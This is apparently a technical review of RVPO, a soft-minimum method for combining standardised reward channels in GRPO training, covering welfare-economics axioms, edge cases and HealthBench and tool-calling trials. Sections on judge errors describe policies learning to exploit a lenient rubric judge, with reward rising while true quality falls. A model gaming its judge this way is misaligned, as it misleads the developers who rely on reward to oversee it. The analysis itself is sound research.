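The soft minimum belongs to a family of averages that economists use to measure welfare when incomes are unequal. For positive numbers $x_1,\dots,x_M$, the *power mean* with exponent $p$ is

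$$P_p(x)=\left(\frac1M\sum_j x_j^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=1$ it is the ordinary average, and in the limit $p\to0$ it is the geometric mean that Gao and colleagues used with GRPO. With $p=-1$ it is the harmonic mean, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity it becomes the lowest number. Standardised rewards are often negative, so they can't go into this formula directly, but their exponentials can. Setting $x_j=e^{Z_j}$ and $p=-k$ gives

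$$A_{\text{soft}}=\ln P_{-k}\!\left(e^{Z_1},\dots,e^{Z_M}\right).$$

For A, the exponentials are 2.72 and 0.37. Their harmonic mean is 0.65, and the logarithm of that is −0.43, the soft minimum for k = 1.

The economist Anthony Atkinson used power means to calculate the income that, if everyone received it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. His exponent is $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ measures aversion to inequality, so RVPO's $k$ corresponds to $\varepsilon=1+k$ on the exponential scale. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) uses the same relation between the two scales when it combines measures of different people's power. Aversion that depends on differences between logarithms is equivalent to aversion that depends on ratios between the original quantities. The soft minimum is the score a response would need on every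 channel to be as good as the uneven one, so a response that scores −0.43 on both channels is as good as A.

Welfare economics also supplies standards for judging the two formulas. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) combines different people's rewards using rules chosen to satisfy several axioms. *Monotonicity* requires that making someone better off never lowers the total. The *Pigou–Dalton principle* favours transfers from better-off to worse-off people. *Translation independence* means that adding the same amount to everyone's reward doesn't change the ranking of the options. Under *independence of unconcerned agents*, people who are indifferent between two options don't affect the ranking of those options.

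The soft minimum satisfies all four conditions when they are applied to channels instead of people. The explicit penalty satisfies Pigou–Dalton and translation independence but fails the other two. For instance, with β = 1 it ranks (1, 0, 0) above (0, 0, 0) but (1, 0, −1) below (0, 0, −1), even though the third channel has the same value within each pair.

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, apply weighted power means with exponents of 1 or less to a language model's objectives, and require non-negative rewards. Their method aims at a target for each objective's average reward over the policy's responses, after the drift penalty, whereas RVPO combines the channels within every response. A policy that alternates between correct but malformed answers and well-formatted wrong ones could therefore count as balanced under their method, while RVPO would penalise each answer. However,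 their method can break the problem into a series of weighted sums and reuse models already trained for each objective, whereas changing $k$ in RVPO requires retraining.

With equal weights, the soft minimum treats equal shortfalls as equally important. This is a reasonable default in welfare comparisons when people's incomes are in the same currency. But reward channels have no common unit, and standardising them only equalises their spread. A shortfall of one standard deviation may be trivial in writing style and dangerous in medical safety.

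## Hard cases for a soft minimum of standardised rewards

The standardised rewards that RVPO combines don't show whether a response is safe or correct, or how much the developer cares about a channel.

### Every response fails the safety channel

Suppose a rollout group contains four unsafe responses, two of them helpful and two unhelpful. The safety scores are all the same, so standardising makes each one 0. The helpfulness scores become 0.87 for the helpful responses and −0.87 for the unhelpful ones.

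| Response | Mean | Soft minimum, k = 1 | Hard minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, unsafe (0.87, 0) | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Unhelpful, unsafe (−0.87, 0) | −0.43 | −0.52 | −0.87 |

Under every rule, the helpful response scores 0.87 more than the unhelpful one. For the soft minimum, the gap is the same whatever the risk coefficient. With $a$ for the standardised helpfulness score, it is

$$\frac1k\ln\frac{1+e^{ka}}{1+e^{-ka}}=a .$$

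So before the final normalisation, RVPO favours helpful unsafe responses over unhelpful ones exactly as much as GDPO does. The table would be the same if all four responses were safe.

In the final step of RVPO, Montero and colleagues subtract the average score of the whole batch, which can make this slightly worse. Under GDPO that average is zero, but a soft minimum is never above the mean, so under RVPO the average is negative whenever channels disagree. Suppose a batch has two prompts, one with the group from the earlier GRPO example, whose soft minima are 0.87, −0.34, −0.34 and −0.87, and one with a group in which all four responses fail everything and score 0. The batch average is −0.08, and after normalisation each of the four failures has an advantage of about +0.2. A constant added to every advantage cancels out over many samples, so this mainly adds noise, but for a prompt that the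 model always fails, the update is entirely noise.

All-fail groups can be common. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 800 groups of four responses, logged while training Qwen3.5-9B on school mathematics problems with a single pass-or-fail reward. Every response failed in 54.75% of the groups and every response passed in 14.5%, so more than two thirds of the groups gave no training signal.

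The average pass rate alone understates how often all four responses in a group agree. If a model passes each prompt 25% of the time, they agree in $0.25^4+0.75^4$, or 32%, of groups. If it passes half of the prompts 50% of the time and never passes the others, the average is still 25%, but the share of groups that agree rises to 56%. Nie and colleagues prove that, for a given average pass rate, differences in difficulty between prompts cannot lower this share.

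Their remedy scores each response against a fixed standard, with +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, regardless of how the rest of the group does. Over seven runs with groups of four, test accuracy rose from 25.5% before training to 73.8% with the fixed standard, but only to 28.4% with the group-relative method. With groups of eight, the fixed standard reached 85.8% and the group-relative method 81.7%, so larger groups solved most of the problem.

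A safety channel could use the same fixed scores. In the example above, the two kinds of response would then have soft minima of −0.45 and −0.94 with k = 1. Training would discourage both unless the batch average were even lower, and the advantage of being helpful would shrink from 0.87 to 0.48. Nie and colleagues tested only a single channel, so this is a calculation, not a result. The fixed standard also has a limit. The average signal from all-fail groups is proportional to

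$$(1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla p,\qquad\text{where}\quad \nabla p=p\,\nabla\ln p,$$

and $p$ is the pass rate, so the signal still fades when safe responses are extremely rare.

Without a fixed scale for standardising rewards, a minor channel can determine the update. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, proves this for GRPO with a small side reward. If all four responses fail the main task and two of them earn a bonus of 0.01, the advantages are 0.87 and −0.87, the same as with a bonus of 1. Reducing the bonus has no effect until its spread is comparable to that of the other reward terms or to the small constant in the denominator. Standardising each channel separately also removes the effect of the bonus's size.

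### A rare success and a rare failure

On a pass-or-fail channel with mixed results, the pass rate $p$ determines the standardised rewards. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves that

$$Z_{\text{pass}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad Z_{\text{fail}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} .$$

In a group of sixteen with one pass, the pass scores +3.87 and each failure −0.26. With fifteen passes, each pass scores +0.26 and the one failure −3.87. (These become 3.75 and 0.25 with the version of the standard deviation that divides by G − 1, which *SPPO* (2026) uses.)

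Suppose only one response in a group passes a hard channel, such as a check for a rare diagnosis, and only one fails an easy channel, such as a check for a polite tone. The table shows every possible combination of pass and fail.

| Hard channel | Easy channel | Mean | Soft minimum, k = 1 | Soft minimum, k = 2 | Hard minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (3.87) | Pass (0.26) | 2.07 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
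| Fail (−0.26) | Pass (0.26) | 0 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.26 |
| Pass (3.87) | Fail (−3.87) | 0 | −3.18 | −3.53 | −3.87 |
| Fail (−0.26) | Fail (−3.87) | −2.07 | −3.21 | −3.53 | −3.87 |

Most responses fail the hard channel and pass the easy one, as in the second row. Compared with them, a response that passes both channels gains 2.07 under the mean, and one that fails both loses 2.07. Under the soft minimum with k = 1, the gain is 0.96 and the loss is 3.17. The soft minimum therefore penalises a response more than the mean does for failing a channel that the rest of the group passed, and rewards it less for passing one that the rest failed.

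In the third row, the only response with the rare diagnosis is also the only rude one. Under the mean, it ties with the other fifteen, so the group produces no update. The soft minimum scores it at −3.18, so the update makes the only example of the hard behaviour much less likely. This penalty is reasonable if the easy channel checks that other software can read the answer, but not if it checks for a polite tone.

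These differences come from standardising as much as from the soft minimum. If a response fails $n$ of $M$ pass-or-fail channels and the scores remain 0 and 1, its soft minimum is

$$-\frac1k\ln\frac{n+(M-n)e^{-k}}{M},$$

which depends only on the number of failures. It ranks responses exactly as the average does and changes only the gaps between them. When RVPO ranks two responses differently from a simple count of passes, it is because their failures have different pass rates.

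This is a serious problem if the soft minimum is meant to fix constraint neglect. A policy that persistently neglects a required channel rarely passes it, and failures on rarely passed channels have standardised scores closest to zero. The soft minimum is better suited to protecting a requirement the model already usually meets. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes how this pattern develops under ordinary GRPO. As accuracy improves, most advantages shrink towards zero while the few remaining failures get increasingly large negative ones.

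Group size also matters, because the same risk coefficient penalises a lone failure more severely in a larger group. The lowest possible standardised reward on a pass-or-fail channel is $-\sqrt{G-1}$ for a group of size $G$, which follows from the formulas in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). This is −1.7 for groups of four, −3.9 for sixteen and −7.9 for sixty-four. Montero and colleagues say the best coefficient depends partly on group size.

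### Does RVPO weight channels by difficulty?

In the May 2026 version of their paper, Montero and colleagues describe RVPO as a "dynamic, difficulty-weighted aggregation mechanism". They argue that the lowest-scoring channel is the hardest for the policy. This would follow for raw pass rates, but standardising gives every channel the same group average of zero, so no channel is lowest on average, and which one is lowest depends on the response.

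The weights from the previous section, which measure how much the soft minimum would change if a channel's score changed slightly, don't consistently increase with difficulty either. In a group with one response in the first row of the table, fourteen in the second and one in the last, the hard channel's average weight is 1.10 times an equal share when k = 1. But when the same channel appears with nine others that each pass independently half the time, its weight falls to about 0.85 times an equal share, because a failure on one of those channels scores −1 and a failure on the hard one scores only −0.26. Under the hard minimum, the hard channel would have almost no weight, since its score would be lowest only when a response passed all nine of the others.

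The October 2026 version includes measurements of these weights. In runs with uncorrupted labels, the "weakest" channel received 1.009 times an equal share under RVPO and 0.922 times under the hard minimum. If that channel is the hardest one, RVPO gave it almost no extra weight and the hard minimum gave it less than an equal share.

But Montero and colleagues identify the weakest channel only by a fixed position in the rubric and report no pass rate or other measure of weakness. Each prompt has its own rubric, so the same position can hold an easy criterion for one prompt and a hard one for the next. We'd expect a share close to 1 if position had little to do with difficulty, so the measurements neither support nor refute the May claim. A proper test would sort the criteria by pass rate within each rollout group and compare their weights.

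### A judge that makes mistakes

Montero and colleagues warn that RVPO may amplify noise, because a low score can come from an unreliable judge instead of a bad response. The effect is strongest when the judge wrongly fails one of the sixteen responses on a criterion that they all meet. The next table shows how much this mistake hurts a response that is average on nine other channels. It also shows how much such a response gains from the opposite mistake, where the judge wrongly passes it on a criterion that all sixteen fail.

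| Aggregation | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.39 | +0.39 |
| Soft minimum, k = 0.5 | −0.93 | +0.18 |
| Soft minimum, k = 1 | −1.74 | +0.10 |
| Soft minimum, k = 2 | −2.72 | +0.05 |
| Hard minimum | −3.87 | 0 |

The soft minimum increases the penalty for an isolated false failure and reduces the reward for an isolated false pass, so it offers some protection against a lucky guess that the judge wrongly passes once.

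The October version also reports tests with deliberately corrupted labels. At 50% label noise, the corrupted channel's weight was 1.194 times an equal share under RVPO and 2.095 times under the hard minimum. If 50% noise means flipping half of the verdicts at random, the channel's verdicts become random, and it fails many responses that do well on other channels. For example, if such a channel fails half of a group while nine others don't vary, its weight is 1.36 times an equal share for k = 1 and 5 times under the hard minimum. The measured increases are smaller but go in the same direction, and they favour the soft minimum over the hard one.

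Montero and colleagues found no detectable effect of this noise on the trained models' performance. This is reassuring about random mistakes, which favour no particular kind of response and tend to cancel over many groups. They didn't test errors that a policy can learn to exploit. Those errors repeatedly reward the same behaviour, so the result is little evidence that they would be harmless too.

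Their own judge, GPT-4o-mini, seems vulnerable to such errors. *MetaRubric* tested it on 1,000 responses that had been credited with meeting a criterion during training. When a stronger model deleted everything that met the criterion but left the generic statements, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the intact response. When the stronger model deleted generic statements instead, the figure was 93.1%, only 11 points higher. The newer GPT-5.4-mini did better, at 69.8% and 95.0%, but still credited most of the responses that had lost the required content.

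In one of the paper's examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it credit for asking.

Suppose two of sixteen responses ask for the location, eleven make the vague remark and three do neither. With an accurate judge, a vague response scores −0.38 on this channel. If the judge counts the remark as asking, it scores +0.48, the same as a response that asks. The channel is then no longer low for these eleven responses, so the soft minimum puts more weight on their other channels and can't correct their failure to ask.

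The effect also changes as an exploit spreads. In the table's setting with k = 1, the first response to contain a phrase that the judge wrongly rewards gains 0.10, compared with 0.39 under the mean. Once fifteen of sixteen responses contain the phrase, a response that omits both it and the required content loses 1.74, again compared with 0.39 under the mean. The soft minimum may therefore slow the discovery of an exploit but make it harder to abandon. This prediction rests on the arithmetic alone. An experiment could test it with CHERRL, the testbed for biased judges from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

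*MetaRubric* also reports full training runs of Qwen3-8B with each of these judges, in which the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger models fell. The paper's remedy takes a minimum within each criterion instead of across criteria. The judge scores whether the response satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it, and the criterion's credit is the lowest of the three scores. Removing these evidence checks, along with a related cap on the whole response, lowered results by 1.22 points on a difficult medical benchmark and by 2.59 on a dental one. These differences are small and come from one run per configuration, but the remedy directly addresses the judge's leniency.

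### Priorities set by the developer

A developer may know in advance that some criteria matter more than others. The medical rubrics used by Montero and colleagues give each criterion a weight for its importance, such as 1.0 for essential criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. In their main runs, they multiply each pass-or-fail score by its weight and then standardise the result. Standardising removes differences in scale, including those created by the weights, so RVPO treats an optional criterion the same as an essential one with the same pass rate.

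Montero and colleagues acknowledge this and tried applying the weights after standardising instead. The next table gives their HealthBench scores for the 7-billion-parameter model, at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Method | Weights applied after standardising | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | No | 0.198 | 0.026 |
| GDPO | Yes | 0.213 | 0.213 |
| RVPO, k from 0.5 to 2 | No | 0.230 | 0.204 |
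| RVPO, k from 0.5 to 2 | Yes | 0.192 | 0.078 |
| RVPO, k from 1 to 2 | Yes | 0.201 | 0.000 |
| RVPO, k = 2 throughout | Yes | 0.160 | 0.106 |

The RVPO paper concludes that RVPO without working weights beats the weighted baselines. This is true at the best checkpoint, but at the end of training weighted GDPO scored 0.213 and RVPO 0.204. Each score comes from a single run and has a margin of error of about 0.009 from the choice of test questions alone, so the final scores don't show which method is better. More importantly, weighted GDPO didn't collapse. If that holds up in repeated runs, restoring the developer's priorities to an ordinary mean may prevent the collapse about as well as a soft minimum does.

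The weights made RVPO worse. Montero and colleagues explain that multiplying by a small weight compresses a criterion's scores, so the soft minimum ignores it too early. That explanation fits failures, because an optional failure moves from −1 to −0.3 and gets less weight than an essential failure at −1. But the same multiplication reverses the priorities among passes. If half the group passes each criterion, a response that meets both scores +1 on the essential criterion and +0.3 on the optional one. With k = 2, the soft minimum then puts 80% of its weight on the optional criterion, because its score is lower. The weighted version in the previous section would avoid this reversal, because it puts fixed weights in front of the exponentials.

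In an ordinary sum, weights applied after standardising can set the balance between rewards. *Two is better than one* (2026) found that standardising two rewards separately, instead of standardising their sum, made the gradient from the less variable reward about ten times as large.

Another option is not to divide by the standard deviation for a channel whose units matter. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) gives a model that works with images a fixed penalty for each unverified request to look at the image again. Standardising would erase the size of this penalty in groups where every response is correct, so the paper only subtracts the group's mean penalty. One extra request then lowers a response's advantage by exactly the fixed penalty.

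### Equal influence and ranking accuracy

Standardising gives channels roughly equal influence, which isn't always an improvement. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* studies judges that give graded scores, each equal to the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". A criterion's *reward gain* is the average score of responses that truly meet it minus the average score of those that don't. When scores are averaged across criteria, a criterion with a gain of 20 has ten times the influence of one with a gain of 2.

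The researchers removed this imbalance by using the true labels to rescale every criterion to a gain of 1. They then measured how often the average score ranked a whole group of responses correctly. After rescaling, this accuracy fell from 75.30% to 70.26% with Mistral-7B as the judge on PointRubric, a dataset with labels for each criterion. With Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, it fell from 84.89% to 79.14% on PointRubric and from 36.99% to 21.95% on a second dataset.

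Rescaling rewards also magnifies their errors. Suppose two criteria have gains of 20 and 2, and both have random errors of about 1 point. Dividing each reward by its gain leaves errors of 0.05 and 0.5, and gives the less reliable criterion as much influence as the reliable one. Standardising is milder than dividing by the gain, because a criterion's random errors also increase its standard deviation. If half the responses meet each criterion, the gains after standardising are about 2.0 and 1.4, so the reliable criterion keeps some of its extra influence.

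This finding applies only weakly to RVPO's medical runs, where the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts. For yes-or-no scores, equalising the gains lowered accuracy by 0.72 points on PointRubric and raised it by 0.71 on the other dataset, with both judges.

The target ranking also limits what the experiment can show about constraint neglect, because it orders responses by the number of criteria they meet. A response that meets nine criteria but fails a safety requirement ranks above one that meets eight, including safety, so the correct ranking by definition lets other criteria fully compensate for a safety failure. The experiment therefore tests whether a rule recovers the count from noisy scores, not whether it protects a required criterion.

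The paper's own method, Dual-Center Clipping, leaves the gains unequal but limits extreme scores. It pools all the scores in a group, splits them into a low and a high cluster, and finds the median of each. It then moves any score outside the range between the medians to the nearer one and averages each response's scores. If the medians are −4 and 6, for example, a response scoring (20, −4, −4) drops from an average of 4 to −0.67, because its one very high score no longer makes up for two failures. A response scoring (6, 5, −4) stays at 2.33 and moves ahead.

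Clipping raised Mistral-7B's ranking accuracy on PointRubric from 75.30% to 77.22%, and Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on the second dataset from 36.99% to 42.12%. Limiting only the high scores worked almost as well, ranking 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly compared with 1,007 for the full method. The researchers also used each rule as a GRPO reward to train Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria, with three runs per rule. The average WritingBench score was 43.32 before training, 45.83 after training with the raw scores and 52.24 after training with clipping.

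Like the soft minimum, clipping limits how much a high score on one channel can make up for failures on others. But it still averages the scores, so enough ordinary successes can outweigh any failure. If the channels give yes-or-no verdicts, clipping doesn't change the ranking.

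## What the trials of variance-penalised training found

Montero and colleagues tested RVPO on medical questions, science questions and tool calling. The medical trial is the most relevant to the argument because it is the only one that combines long checklists with repeated training runs. The May 2026 version of the paper used one run per method. The version of 29 October 2026 averages five runs per method, and the extra runs support the main result but weaken several related claims.

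### How the medical trial worked

The trial used Qwen2.5 base models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, each trained for 300 steps. At every step, the model generated 16 responses to each of 96 prompts. Each prompt had its own checklist of 5 to 17 criteria, which GPT-4o-mini used to judge the responses. The trial compared six ways of turning these judgements into advantages.

| Method | What training rewards |
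|---|---|
| Holistic score | one overall score from a judge that reads the whole checklist, used with GRPO |
| Weighted sum | the weighted share of criteria met, used with GRPO |
| GDPO | the mean of the standardised rewards |
| Explicit penalty | that mean minus the inter-objective variance (β = 1) |
| Hard minimum | the lowest standardised reward |
| RVPO | the soft minimum, with k rising from 0.5 to 2 during training |

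The holistic score is an important comparison because it uses no aggregation formula. It also needs only one verdict per response, while the other five methods need one per criterion.

Montero and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and scored it on the 5,000 questions of HealthBench, on a scale from 0 to 1. They report each method's best checkpoint and its last one. Because they used HealthBench to pick the best checkpoint, the best scores are somewhat too high for every method, while the last scores are not inflated by this selection.

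The paper gives safety as an example of a requirement that averaging can hide, but none of the runs had a separate safety reward. Its trials test the idea only on medical and scientific checklists and on the format of tool calls.

### Five runs instead of one

In the October version, RVPO had a higher average score than GDPO at every model size. The table shows how the 14B results changed between the versions.

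| 14B model | May, one run | October, average of five |
|---|---|---|
| RVPO, best | 0.261 | 0.254 |
| Hard minimum, best | 0.225 | 0.243 |
| Holistic score, best | 0.234 | 0.242 |
| GDPO, best | 0.215 | 0.207 |
| RVPO, final | 0.236 | 0.217 |
| GDPO, final | 0.000 | 0.042 |

RVPO's lead over GDPO at the best checkpoint barely changed, going from 0.046 to 0.047. The lead was much larger at the end of training, because GDPO had lost about 80% of its best score and RVPO about 15%. RVPO's final score was still higher than GDPO's best.

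The comparison with the other methods is much closer. RVPO's lead over the hard minimum shrank from 0.036 to 0.011, and its lead over the holistic score from 0.027 to 0.012. The hard minimum's average is 0.018 higher than the score from its single run in May. That change is larger than either of RVPO's remaining leads, so the order of the top three could easily change with other seeds. At 7B, the explicit penalty and the holistic score both finished training slightly ahead of RVPO.

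These results are good evidence that RVPO works better than GDPO on this task. They are much weaker evidence for the soft minimum in particular, since a harsher rule came close to it at 14B and the simpler variance penalty beat it at 7B. The holistic score also did well, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* similarly found that one overall judgement of the checklist did as well as grouping the criteria.

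### What the May version claimed

The single runs from May cover all six methods at all three sizes. Each cell gives the best score, then the final one.

| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic score | 0.154 / 0.072 | 0.193 / 0.193 | 0.234 / 0.234 |
| Weighted sum | 0.190 / 0.053 | 0.221 / 0.102 | 0.236 / 0.000 |
| GDPO | 0.192 / 0.117 | 0.198 / 0.026 | 0.215 / 0.000 |
| Explicit penalty | 0.184 / 0.011 | 0.227 / 0.178 | 0.188 / 0.163 |
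| Hard minimum | 0.181 / 0.124 | 0.191 / 0.000 | 0.225 / 0.190 |
| RVPO | 0.189 / 0.147 | 0.230 / 0.204 | 0.261 / 0.236 |

The May abstract, which Montero and colleagues also posted on Apple's website, reported a p-value below 0.001 for RVPO's lead over GDPO at 14B. The sample for that p-value is the 5,000 HealthBench questions, so it shows convincingly that one trained model was better than the other, but it can't show that RVPO would win again if someone repeated the training. Testing that requires several training runs per method, which the October version has. RVPO still led in that version, and its abstract no longer gives a p-value.

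The May version also claimed that RVPO was the only multi-reward method to avoid collapse. Its runs are consistent with this if a method counts as collapsing when it does so at any model size. RVPO kept more than three quarters of its best score at all three sizes, while the explicit penalty fell to almost nothing at 3B and the hard minimum fell to zero at 7B. But with five runs per method, the explicit penalty finished ahead of RVPO at 7B, so the claim no longer holds at that size.

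The October abstract is more cautious in other ways. It describes RVPO as reducing the late decline seen in other methods, whereas the May abstract described RVPO as avoiding it. It also reports RVPO's better scores but omits the May abstract's explanation that the model no longer neglected difficult constraints.

One result improved for RVPO. At 3B, its best score in May was slightly below GDPO's (0.189 against 0.192), but its average over five runs is higher than GDPO's.

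GDPO was also a fairly weak baseline in the May runs. At 7B and 14B, the plain weighted sum reached a higher best score than GDPO, even though it lets a high score on one criterion fully offset a low score on another. RVPO beat the weighted sum by 0.009 at 7B and 0.025 at 14B, but trailed it by 0.001 at 3B. Part of RVPO's advantage over GDPO may therefore come from recovering information that GDPO loses, such as the difference between essential and optional criteria, which the weighted sum keeps but standardising removes.

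### Scores on the five HealthBench axes

HealthBench also reports scores on five *axes*: communication quality, instruction following, accuracy, context awareness and completeness. If using the mean leads to neglect of hard requirements and the soft minimum fixes this, we might expect RVPO's gains to be largest on the axes with the lowest scores. The next table gives the scores at the best checkpoints of the May runs, with margins of error of up to 0.010 from the choice of questions.

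| Axis | 3B GDPO | 3B RVPO | 7B GDPO | 7B RVPO | 14B GDPO | 14B RVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication quality | 0.451 | 0.460 | 0.470 | 0.451 | 0.407 | 0.485 |
| Instruction following | 0.289 | 0.274 | 0.325 | 0.301 | 0.258 | 0.321 |
| Accuracy | 0.264 | 0.269 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.313 | 0.364 |
| Context awareness | 0.179 | 0.188 | 0.183 | 0.212 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Completeness | 0.121 | 0.110 | 0.111 | 0.152 | 0.149 | 0.184 |

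Only the 7B model shows the expected pattern. At that size, RVPO scored lower than GDPO on the two highest axes and higher on the other three, with the largest gain on completeness. At 14B, RVPO scored higher on every axis, but the largest gain, 0.078, was on communication quality, already the highest axis. At 3B, RVPO scored 0.110 on completeness, the lowest axis, compared with 0.121 for GDPO.

Even the 7B pattern may have little to do with compensation. The weighted sum, which does not stop strong criteria from offsetting weak ones, scored 0.142 on completeness at 7B, about three quarters of the way from GDPO's score to RVPO's.

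The axes also differ from the reward channels. In training, each channel was one criterion from one prompt's checklist, such as whether the response mentions a particular diagnosis. An axis such as completeness summarises how the finished model does on different questions with different criteria. No training run rewarded completeness as such, and a low score on it could mean that the model neglects some training criteria, that HealthBench's criteria cover things the training checklists didn't, or that complete answers are hard for a small model. A direct test would be to track the pass rate for each criterion during training and check whether the rates for hard criteria rise faster under RVPO.

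### The late collapse

RVPO's clearest advantage is holding up better late in training, but the collapse it reduces doesn't look like constraint neglect. A model that neglects its hard requirements should still do well on the easy ones, but GDPO's answers got worse in every respect that HealthBench measures. In the May run at 14B, communication quality fell from 0.407 to 0.027 and completeness from 0.149 to zero. At 7B, communication quality fell from 0.470 to 0.138.

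One possible cause is that the models learned to exploit the training judge, as in the *MetaRubric* runs with GPT-4o-mini. If so, the soft minimum may have slowed the exploitation. The cause could also be unstable optimisation. Scoring each criterion during training with both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge would help distinguish between these explanations.

The best response to a late collapse depends on its cause. A developer can avoid one by testing checkpoints and stopping early. The methods should then be compared on their best scores, where RVPO's lead over several alternatives is small. Weighted GDPO also avoided the collapse in the single 7B run described in the previous section.

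### How sensitive the results are to k

Montero and colleagues tried eleven settings of the risk coefficient k on the 7B model, six constant and five rising during training. The table also includes GDPO and the hard minimum for comparison. Each row is a single run.

| Risk coefficient | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (GDPO) | 0.198 | 0.026 |
| 0.25 | 0.207 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 0.171 | 0.095 |
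| 1 | 0.194 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.241 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.202 | 0.010 |
| Infinite (hard minimum) | 0.191 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 rising to 2 | 0.214 | 0.132 |
| 0.25 rising to 1 | 0.209 | 0.082 |
| 0.5 rising to 2 | 0.230 | 0.204 |
| 0.5 rising to 5 | 0.198 | 0.139 |
| 1 rising to 2 | 0.143 | 0.000 |

A constant k of 5 gave the highest peak score and also raised completeness to 0.170, compared with 0.111 for GDPO. But that run had fallen to 0.095 by step 300, so Montero and colleagues chose the schedule that raises k from 0.5 to 2. They reason that the model should learn to answer reasonably well under a rule close to a mean before it is trained under a stricter one.

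The table provides some support for this. Four of the schedules start at 0.5 or lower and rise, and three of them finished above every constant setting. The paper's explanation for the fifth schedule's failure, that starting at 1 made the rule too strict too early, is less convincing. A constant k of 2 is stricter from the first step, but it did much better, with a best score of 0.225 and a final score of 0.083. The fifth schedule, which rose from 1 to 2, did worse than constant settings of 1 and 2. Chance differences between runs seem a more likely explanation, and they could also account for the dip at 0.5.

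If so, the sweep is weak evidence of which k is best. The eleven best scores average 0.203, hardly above GDPO's 0.198, and the eleven final scores average 0.089, compared with GDPO's 0.026. The chosen schedule's final score of 0.204 is far above the next highest, 0.139, but the highest of eleven noisy results usually overstates how good that schedule is.

The five runs in the October version remove much of this concern, because five runs are unlikely to all be lucky. But the schedule was still chosen using HealthBench, the same benchmark used to measure the result, while GDPO had no comparable setting to tune. This problem affects the 3B and 14B comparisons less than the 7B one, because the tuning used the 7B model.

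The schedule also may not transfer to other tasks. Montero and colleagues say the best k depends on the number of channels, the group size and how much the objectives conflict. They suggest a constant k of about 1 for a few fixed channels and a rising k when there are many.

Results with the explicit penalty were also erratic. They didn't rise or fall steadily with β, and runs whose schedules ended with β above 1 collapsed early. When β rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the 7B model's best score was 0.215 and its final score was 0.132. When β rose from 0.25 to 1, its best score was 0.221 and its final score was 0.000.

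The second of these schedules is the counterpart of the main RVPO schedule, since β corresponds to roughly k/2. The two runs had similar best scores, 0.221 and 0.230, but the explicit-penalty run then fell to zero while the soft-minimum run held at 0.204. We would expect this if large disagreements between channels cause the trouble, because the explicit penalty can then punish a response for improving. But the run with a constant β of 1, which applies the harshest of these penalties throughout, ended at 0.178 in May and slightly ahead of RVPO in October. The explicit penalty has real mathematical flaws, but these trials don't show that they matter much in training.

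### Tool calling

For tool calling, Montero and colleagues reused the training recipe that Liu and colleagues had used to test GDPO. They used only two reward channels, a graded score for how correct the call was and a pass-or-fail score for its format. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters for about 117 steps, with four responses per prompt and five runs per method.

In the training curves for the 1.5B model, GRPO's format score hardly improved until step 25. GDPO's improved earlier but levelled off before reaching full compliance. RVPO and the explicit penalty reached high scores on both channels, and their format scores varied less from run to run.

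This is the trials' most direct evidence about constraint neglect, because format is one of the reward channels, a rule checks it without a language-model judge, and GDPO and RVPO differ only in how they combine the two scores. Montero and colleagues conclude that under GDPO the model learns to make up for a missing format with a correct call.

The levelling off may also occur without such compensation, because the soft minimum penalises rare failures more than the mean does. Suppose one response in a group of four breaks the format and all four are equally correct. Before the batch normalisation, the malformed response scores 1.00 below the others under the mean and 1.23 below them under the soft minimum with k = 1. The soft minimum pushes harder against the failure even though no difference in correctness offsets it. Both effects could contribute.

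Learning the format faster didn't produce better tool calls on BFCL-v3, the benchmark used earlier. The accuracies are averages over three parts of the benchmark, which is presumably why they are much higher than those Liu and colleagues reported.

| Method | 1.5B accuracy (%) | 3B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.4 | 80.3 |
| GDPO | 71.9 | 80.7 |
| Explicit penalty, β = 1 | 71.3 | 81.4 |
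| RVPO, k = 1 | 71.9 | 80.4 |

Runs of the same method typically differ by about 0.4 points, so RVPO and GDPO are indistinguishable at both sizes. GRPO seems worse at 1.5B, and the explicit penalty may be slightly better at 3B.

In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) tested a different replacement for GDPO and similarly found that a new aggregation rule can raise training reward without making the model better at the task. Their method removes the correlations between channels before adding them, so that the developer's weights aren't distorted when two rewards rise and fall together. They also trained a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model on tool calling. With three rewards, their method earned more training reward than GDPO in all seven pairs of runs, by 3.8% on average, but its accuracy on new problems was slightly lower. With four rewards, it earned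 3.9% more reward over three pairs, and accuracy was 0.03 lower in the two pairs that they tested.

### Science questions

Montero and colleagues also trained models on science checklists and tested them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult science questions. With so few questions, each accuracy score has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, and the differences between methods were within that margin. These were also single runs, so the results can rule out a very large loss of scientific ability but can't be used to rank the methods.

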